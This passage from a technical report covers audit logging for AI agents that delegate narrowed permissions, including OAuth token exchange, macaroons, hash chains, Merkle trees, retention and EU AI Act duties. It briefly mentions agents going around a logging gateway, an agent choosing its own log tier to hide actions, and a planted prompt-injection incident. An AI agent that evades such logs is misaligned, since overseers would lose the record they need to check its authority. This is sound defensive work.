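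The exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If Dana cancels A's token, B's stays valid unless the company has built something to cancel it too. The token service has to log both identifiers when it makes the exchange, because the standard provides no other way for the reviewer to connect the two tokens.

### The "act" claim and its limits

The new token can list the agents in the chain through a field called "act", for actor. B's token might contain the following, where "exp" is the expiry time of 10:30 in the usual computer format:

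```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "read:supplier-88 pay:max-500",
  "exp": 1791189000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-B",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-A" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor, B, is using the token now. Earlier actors are nested inside B's entry, with the earliest one deepest. Anyone who reads this token can tell that Dana's authority went to A and then to B.

The token does not show that A could pay 5,000 euros. The "act" field identifies only the actors, and the IETF standard does not allow it to contain entries such as an expiry time. The single scope at the top belongs to the current token.

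Earlier actors are also for information only. The standard forbids a service from using them to decide whether to allow an action, so the payment system may not refuse B because A appears in the chain. To honour Dana's withdrawal, it needs another source, such as a list of withdrawn tokens.

The list of actors may be missing. Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation, where B acts for Dana under its own name, from impersonation, where the token presents B as Dana. The server's policy determines which one applies. With impersonation, the payment system would log a payment by Dana, and nothing in the token would show that B made it. An agent may also appear twice in a chain if it exchanges its own token again. The number of actors is therefore an unreliable count of delegations.

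Two individual drafts try to fill these gaps. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating a chain over several exchanges, and define six profiles for doing so. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent way to represent delegated actors across OAuth token types. Better rules for the chain would make B's ancestry more reliable, but the log would still need to record the scope at each step.

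### Macaroons and Biscuit: the holder can narrow a token alone

A macaroon is a token that carries a list of conditions, called caveats. Any holder can add a caveat without contacting the issuer, and nobody can remove one. This works because of HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code that nobody can produce without the key. Suppose the token service has a secret key K:

1. It calculates s₀ = HMAC(K, token identifier).
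2. It adds the caveat c₁, "pay up to 5,000 euros, until 12:00", and calculates s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁). It gives A the identifier, c₁ and s₁.
3. A adds the caveat c₂, "pay up to 1,000 euros, until 10:30", and calculates s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂). It gives B the identifier, both caveats and s₂, but keeps s₁.
4. B presents the token. The payment system, which also has K, recalculates s₂ and checks the payment against both caveats.

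B would need s₁ to remove c₂, and it cannot compute s₁ from s₂. B can still add a third caveat and pass the token on.

In a macaroon system, any service that checks tokens itself needs the secret key, which would also let it create them. *Biscuit* (Couprie, 2021) describes tokens that avoid this by combining the macaroon's narrowing with public-key signatures. A service can then check a token with a public key but cannot use that key to issue new ones. A Biscuit token consists of blocks, and a holder narrows it by adding one. If anyone alters or removes a block, the signature check fails. According to Biscuit's documentation, a single failed caveat invalidates the whole token.

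The important difference for the log is that the token service takes no part in the delegation at 10:01. It cannot lower A's 1,000 euros to 500, so the company's policy on sub-agents has no effect unless the payment system applies it. It also cannot record a refusal, because A sends it no request. If B never uses the token, the only evidence of the delegation may be on the machines that run A and B.

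If B does use it, the payment system receives more information than it would under Token Exchange. Both caveats are in the token, so a single log entry could show the 5,000-euro limit before narrowing and the 1,000-euro limit after. The entry would not show when the second caveat was added, who added it, or whether the same agent added both, because an ordinary caveat or block does not identify its author.

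Dantuluri and Sundi reach a similar assessment from reading the specifications. They give macaroons and Biscuit full marks for narrowing, but rate Biscuit's audit support as partial and say macaroons have none. They rate Token Exchange as partial on both. None of the nine standards they compare gets full marks for audit.

A company has several ways to make these reductions visible, all with a cost:

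| Remedy | What the log gains | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only the token service may narrow tokens | Every reduction and every refusal | A network request for each delegation, and no delegations while the service is down |
| The receiving service logs all caveats | Every reduction in a token that somebody uses | More storage, a change to every service, and no trace of unused tokens |
| The harness logs each caveat it adds | Unused tokens as well | Trust in the harness |
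| The receiving service rejects tokens without a receipt from the log | Every reduction that could have an effect | Contact with the log for each delegation, which removes most of the benefit of working offline |

Biscuit tokens can also be sealed, which a guide by the data firm Space and Time describes as a way to stop further narrowing. Sealing is not enough on its own to enforce the first remedy, because it does not prevent copying. If B has a sealed token and needs help from another agent, it can still hand over the whole token, which is worse than handing over a narrower one without logging it. The company would also need to tie the token to B's identity so that no other agent could use it.

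Narrowing permissions for payments is worth a network request. Offline narrowing suits large numbers of low-risk reads, provided that the services log the caveats they receive.

### What existing products log

Identity services already record some of the necessary events. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, an undated article about the company's own product, describes agents that use tokens in a person's name, so ordinary logs appear to show the person acting. Auth0 stores the tokens for outside services such as Google and Salesforce, and an agent must fetch one each time it needs access. The table lists those events alongside the OpenTelemetry conventions for tracing agents.

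| Event | What the log can show | What a narrowing record would still need |
|---|---|---|
| A user connects a Google account (Auth0) | The consent and the scopes the user granted | The scope each agent received |
| An agent fetches or refreshes a token (Auth0) | When it did so, and for which account | Whether it passed the token on |
| The scopes change (Auth0) | The new permissions | The cause and what enforces them |
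| An agent asks for approval (Auth0) | The request, and whether the user approved, refused or let it expire | The agent's scope before the request |
| Software creates an agent (OpenTelemetry) | The agent, its model and perhaps its instructions | All permissions |

The approval events are the most useful of these. In Auth0's example, an agent must request an "export customers" scope before exporting a customer list. The user receives a notification on her phone, and the agent gets the token only if she approves. The article recommends attaching one identifier to the request and everything that follows, so that a reviewer can match the approval to the export.

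Its worked examples all cover delegation from a person to an agent, and none continues to a sub-agent. If agent A fetched a Google token and handed it to sub-agent B, the log would show A's fetch and attribute any file B opened to A. A company that relies on Auth0 would have to keep its own record of that delegation.

### Hash chains, with three records

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the record changes the fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second record with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each record includes the fingerprint of the record before it.

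B's record was N-58. Suppose N-57 is Dana's grant to A and N-59 is her withdrawal. The fingerprints here are invented and much shorter than real ones, which are usually 64 characters long:

| Record | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-57 | Dana lets A pay up to 5,000 euros | 00 | 3f |
| N-58 | B receives 500 euros | 3f | a1 |
| N-59 | Dana withdraws A's right to pay | a1 | c7 |

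Suppose someone changes B's 500 euros to 5,000 after an embarrassing payment. The fingerprint of N-58 changes from a1 to, say, 9e, but N-59 still contains a1, so anyone who checks the chain will find the mismatch.

The forger can get around this in two ways. One is to recalculate N-59 as well, which gives a consistent chain that ends in a different fingerprint. The other is to delete N-59, which leaves a shorter but valid chain because no later record refers to it. Deletion is more dangerous in Dana's case, because without the withdrawal, B's payment at 10:12 looks authorised. The only defence against either forgery is to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint, c7, where the forger cannot reach it.

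### Merkle trees and outside logs

A hash chain is slow to check if a reviewer wants only one record out of a million. A Merkle tree solves this by combining fingerprints in pairs until a single one, the root, remains. With H as the hash function, and L57, L58 and L59 as the fingerprints of the three records:

- P = H(L57, L58)
- Q = H(L59, L59), with the last fingerprint repeated because the number is odd
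- Root = H(P, Q)

To prove that N-58 is in the log, the company supplies the record together with L57 and Q. The reviewer calculates L58 from the record, then P, then the root, and compares the result with a root saved earlier. The reviewer does not need the text of the other two records. The proof needs about ten fingerprints for a log of a thousand records and about twenty for a million.

Because the fingerprint is repeated, a log that contained N-59 twice would have the same root as this one. The reviewer therefore also has to check the number of records or their sequence numbers.

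The root still has to be stored where the company cannot change it. A transparency log is an append-only log run by an outside service, which returns a signed receipt for each entry. According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, once the service has issued a receipt, nobody can deny that the record existed in that form at that time. The log also prevents a forgery in which the company shows its auditor a chain that includes Dana's withdrawal and shows the supplier another that omits it. Each chain is consistent by itself, so no internal check can detect the forgery. The auditor and the supplier would discover the difference only if both compared their chains with the same outside log.

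This moves trust to the outside service. For the most demanding cases, the draft proposes registering each record with several services and checking that they agree. It also calls for registering each record before it leaves the system that produced it, or as soon as the network allows, because until then the company can rewrite the record unnoticed.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, put these methods together for agents and measured the result. Their prototype, about 1,500 lines of Python, intercepts each tool call and records eight things:

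- the action the model proposed, without its reasoning
- the rules that applied, their verdicts and the policy version
- any human approval, including the prompt the person saw
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the documents and tool results the agent had used
- the versions of the software
- for delegated work, the agent that asked, the scope it delegated, and the fingerprint of the corresponding event in that agent's log

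The last item comes close to a narrowing record. It gives the scope B received and a pointer to A's log, but not the scope A held or requested.

The recorder writes each event in a format that always produces the same bytes for the same content. JSON, the usual format for logs, allows more than one way to write the same number or fields, and each version would have a different fingerprint. The recorder puts the full content in separate storage, which the operator can encrypt, and adds only a short record with the content's fingerprint to the chain.

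After every 100 events, the recorder closes the batch and builds a Merkle tree. If M_t is the root of batch t, it calculates

R_t = H(M_t, R_{t−1})

and publishes R_t on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Because each R_t depends on the one before, a missing batch breaks the sequence. The blockchain receives only this value and a pointer to the previous one, so it does not reveal what the agent did.

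The tests used synthetic workloads of up to 10,000 events and added one layer of protection at a time. To test for tampering, the team edited, deleted or reordered events at ten places in a 10,000-event log. They also created forks, in which a second log matches the first up to a point and then diverges.

| Version | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
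|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% |
| Structured events | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% |
| Plus hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| Plus Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| Plus blockchain | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain missed one place in ten, the last event, for the same reason that someone could delete N-59. It detected every reordering, and no version raised a false alarm.

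These detection rates mostly confirm that the software implements the mathematics correctly. They also assume that the verifier has an untouched copy of what it compares against. The test's 10,000 events divide evenly into batches of 100, so the last event was probably in a closed batch. In normal use, up to 99 recent events may be waiting for their batch to close, and only the hash chain protects them.

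According to the paper's abstract, the full system "adds" about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but the results table gives these as totals. The increase over the plain log is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The slowest one per cent of events took around 30 milliseconds, because closing a batch includes signing a blockchain transaction. A production system could do the signing in the background. These delays are tiny compared with the time a model takes to choose an action.

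Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about 2.30 dollars on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or 6,885 dollars on Ethereum itself. The team measured the computing effort on a test network and assumed the prices. At one event per second, a batch takes 100 seconds to fill, so an attacker who takes over the machine can rewrite about 100 seconds of history. Batches of ten events would cut this to about ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to about 23 dollars.

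Most companies do not need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that two organisations with an agreed auditor may do better with a transparency log or a timestamping service. Amazon's CloudTrail protects its cloud logs with a similar hash chain, which works as long as the parties trust Amazon. A blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on anyone to trust. It is the only tested version that a neutral outsider could verify, as Bindschaedler and colleagues say, but they did not test any of the alternatives.

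The search results need more caution. The team planted a prompt injection attack in an invented log and asked whether an agent had delegated the destructive action. Searching the plain log for "delegation" returned 13 events, one of them relevant (a precision of 0.077). A query on the structured fields returned only the relevant event (1.0). When the question was which safety rule had applied, text search returned 79 events, one of them relevant (0.013), and the structured query again had a precision of 1.0.

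Each of these figures comes from one question about one planted incident, written by the people who built the system. The comparison was a basic text search instead of a log analysis product. A reviewer could also read the 13 events in a few minutes. The structured events scored 1.0 even without the hash chain or the blockchain, so the improvement came from having a delegation field. A company could get the same improvement with an ordinary database.

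To check the invented workloads, the team replayed five recorded runs of a coding agent, with 38 events in all. The pattern of overhead was similar, but none of the events was a delegation or an approval, so the team has not tested the recorder's delegation field on real data.

### A protected record can still be false

Tamper evidence shows that nobody has changed a record since the company committed to it, which is useful only if the record was right at the time. If a faulty token service grants B 5,000 euros but logs 500, the hash chain will preserve the wrong amount, every fingerprint will match, and the entry will pass a check against any outside log.

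An attacker who controls the recording machine can write false entries from then on, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that no such system can prevent this. The system can only protect entries written before the attacker took control. They also state that their recorder does not aim for completeness. An event that never reaches the recorder is never added to the chain, so its absence leaves no gap.

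One partial answer is remote attestation, in which special hardware issues a signed statement of exactly which software a machine is running. A reviewer could then check that the gateway was running the published code when it wrote an entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this as future work, and Kühlewind and Birkholz make it an optional part of their architecture. Attestation makes the recorder harder to tamper with, but correct code will still record false information that another system supplies.

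A second source is more helpful against false entries. If the token service logged a limit of 500 euros and the payment system accepted 3,000 with the same token, one of them is wrong. The signed token would show what the service had granted, so at least one of the two should keep a copy or a fingerprint of it.

### Finding missing records

Sequence numbers are the simplest way to detect missing records. If the token service numbers its records, a reviewer who finds N-57 followed by N-59 knows that N-58 is missing. Records missing from the end of the log leave no gap in the numbers, so the service should also log its latest number at regular intervals, even when nothing has happened. If it does this every five minutes and the log stops at 10:05, the reviewer should ask why there is no 10:10 entry.

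Numbers also fail if the service issues a token and never writes the record. To prevent this, the service can write the record first and put its number in the token. The payment system would then reject any token without a number. However, delegation would stop whenever the log is unavailable, which is reasonable for payments but probably excessive for reading a public web page.

The strongest check is to compare the log with that of the service that received the action, since an agent can bypass a gateway but cannot make a payment without the payment system. Suppose the payment system had logged four payments that morning:

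| Payment system | Gateway | Narrowing record | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12, 300 euros, token T-2 | Logged | N-58 | All three records agree |
| 10:14, 120 euros, token T-2 | Nothing | N-58 | The call went around the gateway, or the gateway lost the entry |
| 10:20, 450 euros, token T-9 | Logged | Nothing | The token service wrote no record, or someone removed it |
| 10:25, 80 euros, no token identifier | "Delegation unknown" | Cannot be matched | Nobody can say whose authority this was |

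The comparison shows that a record is missing or a route is open, but not why. It also depends on the two logs being independent, because an administrator who can edit both can remove a payment from each. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture cannot help when a service refuses to record what it did, or when the operators of every component collude.

In the last row, the gateway marked the missing delegation as unknown, as Mishra and Sharad propose, so the reviewer does not have to guess what a blank field means. The gateway should record the basic entry even if it cannot work out the other fields, because an incomplete record is much easier to investigate than a missing one. A company can also count incomplete entries each week, and a sudden rise probably means an update has broken something.

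Mishra and Sharad add a check against a list of the tools the agents are supposed to use. If a listed tool never appears in the gateway's log, agents may be reaching it by another route. But B may not have needed the tool, and the gateway's log would look the same in either case, so their claim that evasion is possible but not silent goes too far. Only the tool's own log can show which happened. If the tool keeps no log, the reviewer should report that part of B's activity as unknown.

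## How much detail to keep and for how long

Nobody will ever question most delegations, but dropping the narrowing records would save a company very little log space. In synthetic runs of the prototype by Shah and Kathrotia, a delegation record averaged 530 bytes and an action record 711. The stress test by Mishra and Sharad used 200,000 to 2 million delegations a day, with 20 to 500 events each.

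With 200,000 delegations a day and 100 actions under each, the daily totals are:

- delegation records: 200,000 × 530 bytes = 106 MB
- action records: 200,000 × 100 × 711 bytes = 14.2 GB

The delegation records make up about 0.7 per cent of the log. Their share depends on the number of actions:

| Actions per delegation | Delegation records | Action records | Share of delegation records |
|---|---|---|---|
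| 20 | 106 MB | 2.8 GB | 3.6% |
| 100 | 106 MB | 14.2 GB | 0.7% |
| 500 | 106 MB | 71.1 GB | 0.15% |

Data from real use give some support to the figure of 100 actions. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers worked with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Sessions averaged 101 tool calls, although the median was only 25 and the busiest one per cent had 1,438 or more. But a session often includes several user requests, and the average request led to 10.8 tool calls. If each request were a separate delegation, the delegation records would make up about 6.5 per cent of the total.

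The 530-byte record also lacks some fields in the minimum narrowing record, such as the cause and what enforces each limit. If those fields made the record four times as long, it would still take up 3 per cent of the log at 100 actions per delegation. The fields that link each action to its delegation would take more space, adding 4.9 GB a day at 247 bytes per event, the figure from Mishra and Sharad's small test.

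### Prompts, tool results and screenshots

Most of the volume comes from content, meaning the text and images that an agent reads and writes. Models process text in tokens of about four characters, which are unrelated to the tokens used as credentials. In the *TraceLab* sessions, each step of an agent's work typically added 1,700 to 1,900 tokens of new text, or about 7 KB. The agent also reread its history at every step, a median of 119,000 tokens, or nearly 500 KB.

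A log of a delegation with 100 tool calls would cover roughly 83 steps, based on the 1.2 tool calls per step that Zhu and colleagues counted.

| Material | Per delegation | Per day, at 200,000 delegations |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation record | 530 bytes | 106 MB |
| Action records | 71 KB | 14.2 GB |
| New text at each step | 0.6 MB | 116 GB |
| The whole prompt at each step | 40 MB | 8 TB |
| A screenshot after each action | 100 MB | 20 TB |

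The last row assumes 1 MB per screenshot. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand screenshots take between hundreds of megabytes and several gigabytes, but they did not measure this.

*The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured the data that agents left on disk in a company's working system for preparing supply-chain quotes. The median task left 715 KB, about ten times as much as the action records for 100 calls. One task in ten left 81 MB or more, and one task left 131 MB after delivering only 2.6 MB of finished files. The operator reported about 56 GB for roughly a thousand rounds of work, an average of about 56 MB each, so a few large tasks probably account for most of the storage.

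The amount of data also depends on the software. Yu and colleagues gave eight agent frameworks the same questions about the same documents. The five that saved data and answered everything correctly saved between 0.32 MB and 5.10 MB per task. Six of the eight saved enough to rebuild the conversation exactly, and of those six, the one that saved the least needed only 0.33 MB.

The main cause of the difference was repeated copying. If an agent adds m bytes at each step and the framework saves the whole history every time, the total after T steps is

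m + 2m + … + Tm = m × T(T + 1) / 2

If an agent reads a 2 KB status file 200 times, the file contents take up 0.4 MB if the framework saves each reading once, but about 40 MB if it saves the whole history after each reading. In the actual test, LangGraph stored 323 MB. The rest presumably came from the model's own messages and from more than one save per round. A company that finds its agent logs too large should check for repeated saves of the whole history before it deletes anything an auditor might need.

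### Full copies, changes and references

A narrowing record can contain the full scope or only what changed. The growth in the formula above does not apply to scopes, because a narrowed scope is no larger than the one it came from. B's scope fits in a few lines, so the log should store it in full.

Long lists are harder to store compactly. If A may pay any of 400 named suppliers and each entry takes 40 bytes, a full copy of A's scope takes 16 KB, and 200,000 copies a day would take 3.2 GB. If B's scope is narrowed to one supplier, storing only the change wouldn't help, because a list of the 399 removed suppliers is longer than the one entry that remains. The shortest complete record would contain B's new scope and a fingerprint of A's scope. A's full scope would be stored once, and many records could refer to that copy.

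Storing changes works better when a long-lived grant loses one supplier at a time. If each change takes 100 bytes and the system writes a full copy every 50 records, the average is

(16,000 + 49 × 100) / 50 = 418 bytes

Storing only the changes between full copies makes reconstruction less reliable. If one change is missing, the reconstructed scope is wrong for every version until the next full copy, which could be up to 49 versions. The system should also write a full copy after any failure, and store a fingerprint of the resulting scope with each change so that a reviewer can detect the error.

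The same choice applies to policies. A 32-byte fingerprint of version 7 can prove that a text someone produces later is the right one, but nobody can recreate the text from it. The company therefore has to keep the text of every policy for as long as any record refers to it. Otherwise, a team that cleans up an old policy folder could leave thousands of records referring to missing text, even without touching the log.

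A log can also store references to prompts and tool results instead of their full text. Yu and colleagues wrote a program of about 300 lines that keeps one copy of each long piece of text in a separate store and leaves its fingerprint and a short preview in the original file. This made the saved data 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller, and the program passed the restoration tests on all 310 files.

Older methods for shrinking logs come from operating systems, which can record every file a program opens. They achieve large savings, but an agent's log needs some of the entries they remove:

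- **Discarding dead ends.** According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement* (2021), a method called LogGC removed 93 per cent of log data on client machines and 97 per cent on servers. It deletes entries about things that no longer exist and had no further influence. A refused delegation would look like that, and so would a grant that B never used.
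- **Replacing repeated sequences with templates.** *Ellipsis* (2022) can restore the order of events and their important arguments, but not their exact times or running numbers. In the paper's example, the restored time is a range of eleven billionths of a second, which is harmless. A range from 10:09 to 10:12 would leave a reviewer unable to tell whether B paid before Dana's withdrawal. Without the running numbers, a reviewer could not detect missing entries either.
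- **Removing duplicates.** *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes a system that drops near-identical entries within a time window before it signs the log. If an agent retried a payment and paid 300 euros twice, the second payment could look like a duplicate entry. An auditor would then have a perfectly protected record of one payment.

A company can use ordinary compression on all its records because it loses no information. It should not apply the methods above to records of grants, withdrawals, refusals or payments.

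### What sampling would do to Dana's log

Debugging tools often keep only a random sample of traces, because one call in ten can be enough for a developer to find out why a tool is slow. But an auditor usually has a question about a particular action, and sampling may have removed the records needed to answer it.

To judge B's payment at 10:12, a reviewer needs Dana's grant to A (N-57), B's grant (N-58) and Dana's withdrawal (N-59). Suppose each of these records has a 90 per cent chance of being kept in the log, and the payment system still has its record of the payment.

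| Records that remain | Probability | What the reviewer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 72.9% | B no longer had the right to pay |
| Both grants, but not the withdrawal | 8.1% | B had the right to pay, which is wrong |
| At least one grant is missing | 19.0% | The chain is incomplete |

The wrong conclusion is more dangerous than the incomplete chain because nothing in the log would make the reviewer suspicious. If the log kept only one record in ten, all three records would remain in one case out of a thousand.

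Sequence numbers would not reveal the problem, because gaps are normal in a sampled log. Someone who deleted N-59 on purpose could blame the sampling. Missing grants also make it harder to trace a whole job. Mishra and Sharad point out that without the links between delegations, a search for everything done under one grant and its descendants has no well-defined answer. If N-58 were missing, B's payments would not appear in a list of what agents did under Dana's authority.

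Sampling whole delegation chains avoids some of this. Each component can calculate a number from the identifier of the original grant and keep the records only if the number falls within a set range. All the components then select the same chains, so each selected chain is complete. The log still contains nothing about the other chains, so sampling suits the content of low-risk work, such as the text of public web pages, but not the grants themselves.

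### The case for more detail and the case for less

The best reason to keep more detail is that nobody knows in advance what questions people will need the log to answer. The row on payees in B's record, for example, matters only if B pays the wrong supplier. A system can delete detail later but cannot collect it later. This matters particularly for screenshots. Shah and Kathrotia note that an agent can often run a command again to get its output, while a web page may have changed a minute later.

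Cost is the most obvious reason to keep less, but the volumes above show that it applies only to content. Other objections also apply to small records.

Logs contain personal data. An agent that handles customer complaints will read names, addresses and perhaps medical details, and a log of its tool results would copy all of them somewhere the customers would not expect. The log also records what Dana asked for and when, which her employer could use to monitor her.

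Such a log would be useful to attackers. Prompts and tool results may include passwords or confidential contracts. Even without that content, narrowing records show which agents have the widest authority and which limits are marked "no enforcement", details that help attackers as well as auditors.

People can read only a small part of the log. Reviewing 200,000 delegations at one minute each would take more than 400 people a full working day. This is a reason to improve searches and summaries more than to delete records, but extra fields that nobody understands make a log harder to search.

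An attacker can also flood the log. A hijacked agent that requested 1,000 forbidden delegations a second would generate about 46 GB of refusal records a day, at 530 bytes each. Shah and Kathrotia treat flooding as an unsolved problem and warn that an attacker could overflow a log buffer so that the system loses real entries. A company can limit the damage by combining identical refusals into one entry with a count and the first and last times, and by suspending an agent that keeps asking. It should also reserve separate storage for grants and withdrawals so that refusals can't push them out.

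On balance, the company should keep all narrowing records but only selected content. The records are small, and losing a few can reverse the answer to an auditor's question. Content takes up most of the space and includes most of the personal data.

### Tiers based on the consequences of an action

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers, already has a simple way to vary the detail in an audit log. Administrators write rules that assign each type of request to one of four levels:

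- **None:** no entry.
- **Metadata:** who made the request, when, for what resource and with what operation, but not its content.
- **Request:** the metadata and the content of the request.
- **RequestResponse:** the metadata, the request and the reply.

An agent's log could follow the same pattern, with two changes. The "None" level should not be available for anything that affects authority, and each action's level should depend on its consequences.

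| Tier | Examples | What to keep about each action |
|---|---|---|
| All tiers | Grants, reductions, withdrawals, approvals, refusals | The complete record, without sampling |
| Low | Reading public pages or internal manuals | Metadata with the delegation identifier, and perhaps the content for a sample of chains |
| Medium | Reading customer records, editing a draft | Metadata, arguments and a fingerprint of the result |
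| High | Payments, deletions, messages to outsiders | Metadata, arguments, the result, and the prompt that led to the action |

B's reading of supplier 88's invoices would be in the medium tier, and its 300-euro payment would be in the high tier. The enforcement point should choose the tier based on the tool and its arguments, because an agent that could choose its own tier could hide what it did. If the enforcement point doesn't recognise a tool, it should use the high tier.

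Actions with serious consequences often involve sensitive content. Kubernetes' sample policy logs only metadata for changes to stored passwords, because logging the content of the request would put the passwords in the log. An agent's log can store a fingerprint of the secret or leave the secret out, while keeping everything else about the action.

A fixed tier can also be wrong when an action's importance depends on what happens later. Reading a customer list is routine, so the log may keep only metadata for it. If the agent sends the list to an outside address an hour later, the log won't show what the agent read. One remedy is to keep the new text from all tiers for a short time and reduce it later, unless a high-tier action or a refusal occurs in the same chain. At the volumes estimated above, a week of new text would take about 0.8 TB, which is affordable for a company with 200,000 delegations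 a day.

### Protecting the people in the log

Before publishing the *TraceLab* sessions, Zhu and colleagues deleted the text of all messages and tool calls, kept only its length in characters, and replaced the names of users and projects with pseudonyms. The remaining data is still good enough for studying how agents load a server, but it would be useless for checking whether B paid the right supplier. An audit log therefore needs methods that hide information from most people and still let an auditor recover it.

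An ordinary hash does little to hide a short text, even though it hides long texts well. If there are a million possible customer numbers, anyone who finds the hash of one in a log can compute all million hashes within seconds and find the match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using keyed hashes for identifiers in the log. HMAC, the keyed hash function that macaroons use, prevents this attack as long as the person reading the log doesn't have the key.

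Keeping prompts and tool results in a separate encrypted store, as the Agent Flight Recorder allows, hides them from most readers. If a customer has the right to have her data erased, the company can also delete the text, or the only key to it, without breaking the hash chain, because the chain contains only a fingerprint of the text. The fingerprint should be keyed so that nobody can later use it to test guesses about the deleted text.

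Storing one shared copy of each text complicates deletion. If two customers' records refer to the same text, deleting it for one also removes it for the other, while deleting only one reference leaves the text in place. Yu and colleagues recommend counting the references and deleting the text when none remain. They also recommend a separate store for each customer organisation. In a shared store, one organisation could submit a text and learn from the system's response that another organisation had already stored it.

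Most reviews need only the narrowing records and the metadata of the actions. The system can require a stated reason and a second person's approval before anyone reads the content, and it should log that access too. Kühlewind and Birkholz would let a system encrypt content so that only a particular auditor can read it.

Recording the same delegation identifier in every service's log makes auditing easy, but it also lets the services combine their logs and follow Dana from her payments to her travel bookings. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or an encrypted one that only the auditor can read. When work passes to another company, the first company can replace the whole delegation chain with a meaningless code and keep its own record of what the code stands for. This prevents the other company from learning who took part and roughly how large the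 job was.

Some information leaks even if the log hides all the content. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that registering a fingerprint with an outside transparency log reveals that something happened at that time. A company could register one Merkle root for each hour's records instead, which would hide the individual times but leave up to an hour of records without outside protection.

### How long to keep the records

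A narrowing record should last at least as long as any record of an action that depended on it. If Dana's company keeps payment records for ten years but narrowing records for only six months, then after six months it will be able to prove that B paid 300 euros but not that B was allowed to. Keeping ten years of delegation records at 530 bytes each would take about 390 GB, compared with 2.6 TB for six months of action records.

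The retention period should start when a grant ends, not when the system writes the record. Suppose that on 2 January Dana gives an agent a grant with no expiry date, and the system deletes each record six months after writing it. In September the agent could still use the grant, but the log would no longer contain it. The same rule should apply to the parent grants, the policy texts, and the keys needed to read or check any of these records.

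If an agent saves a sentence from a web page to its long-term memory and acts on it a year later, a reviewer will want to know where the sentence came from. Shah and Kathrotia therefore require a company to keep the original conversation for as long as the memory exists. For personal data, it may be better to delete the memory and the conversation together.

Deleting old records from a hash chain also takes preparation. If the company closes a segment of the log each month, it can later delete a whole segment and keep only the final hash, which the next segment links to. Deleting single entries from the middle of the chain would look the same as tampering.

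Kühlewind and Birkholz give no retention periods and leave that guidance to a later document. The law supplies some.

### The EU AI Act and the logging standards

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems for screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. Paying suppliers' invoices is not on its list of high-risk uses, so the logging duties would probably not apply to Dana's agent. Three articles of the Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, cover logging:

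| Article | Whom it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their name | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
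| 26 | Deployers, who use a system in their work | Keep the automatic logs under their control for the same minimum period |

Other EU or national laws can change the six-month minimum, and the Act mentions data protection law in particular. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law requires. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use can be both provider and deployer.

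These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

None of the three articles mentions delegation between agents or permission narrowing. A company could reasonably argue that Article 12 covers them anyway, because an agent with too much authority is a risk, and nobody can monitor whether it stays within its limits without knowing what they are. But a provider could argue that a log of inputs and outputs is enough. The Act lists specific events only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features.

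Technical standards may eventually add detail. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes two that relate to Article 12, neither of them final in early June 2026:

- **ISO/IEC 24970** is an international standard for logging events in AI systems. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as "under publication", in final production steps that take up to seven weeks, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body, already gives it a 2026 number. A European version is also in preparation.
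- **prEN 18229-1** is a European draft. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, the European standards bodies submitted it for comment on 28 May 2026 and plan to publish it in May 2027. They list it as not harmonised with the Act, which means that following it does not give a company a legal presumption of compliance.

According to ISO's summary, the standard will cover common capabilities, requirements and an information model for event logs, to be used with a risk management system. The summary does not mention delegation, so a company should check the final text for fields that record the scope before and after a reduction, and be ready to add them if they are missing.

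## Reviewing an agent's actions against the record

A review usually starts with a question about one action, such as a 300-euro payment that nobody in Dana's department remembers approving. The reviewer then works through seven steps:

1. Fix the action and its time. Write down what happened (300 euros to supplier 88), when B sent the request, when the payment system accepted it and when the money moved.
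2. Find the delegation. The token identifier T-2 leads to record N-58 and delegation D-2, and from there to D-1 and Dana.
3. Obtain the authority in force by applying every grant, limit, expiry and withdrawal in the chain, up to the moment when the payment system accepted the request.
4. Compare the action with that authority, including the amount, the resource, the number of uses and any condition, such as a required confirmation.
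5. Check the receiving service's own log to confirm that the action took place, which token it used, and when the service applied the latest withdrawal.
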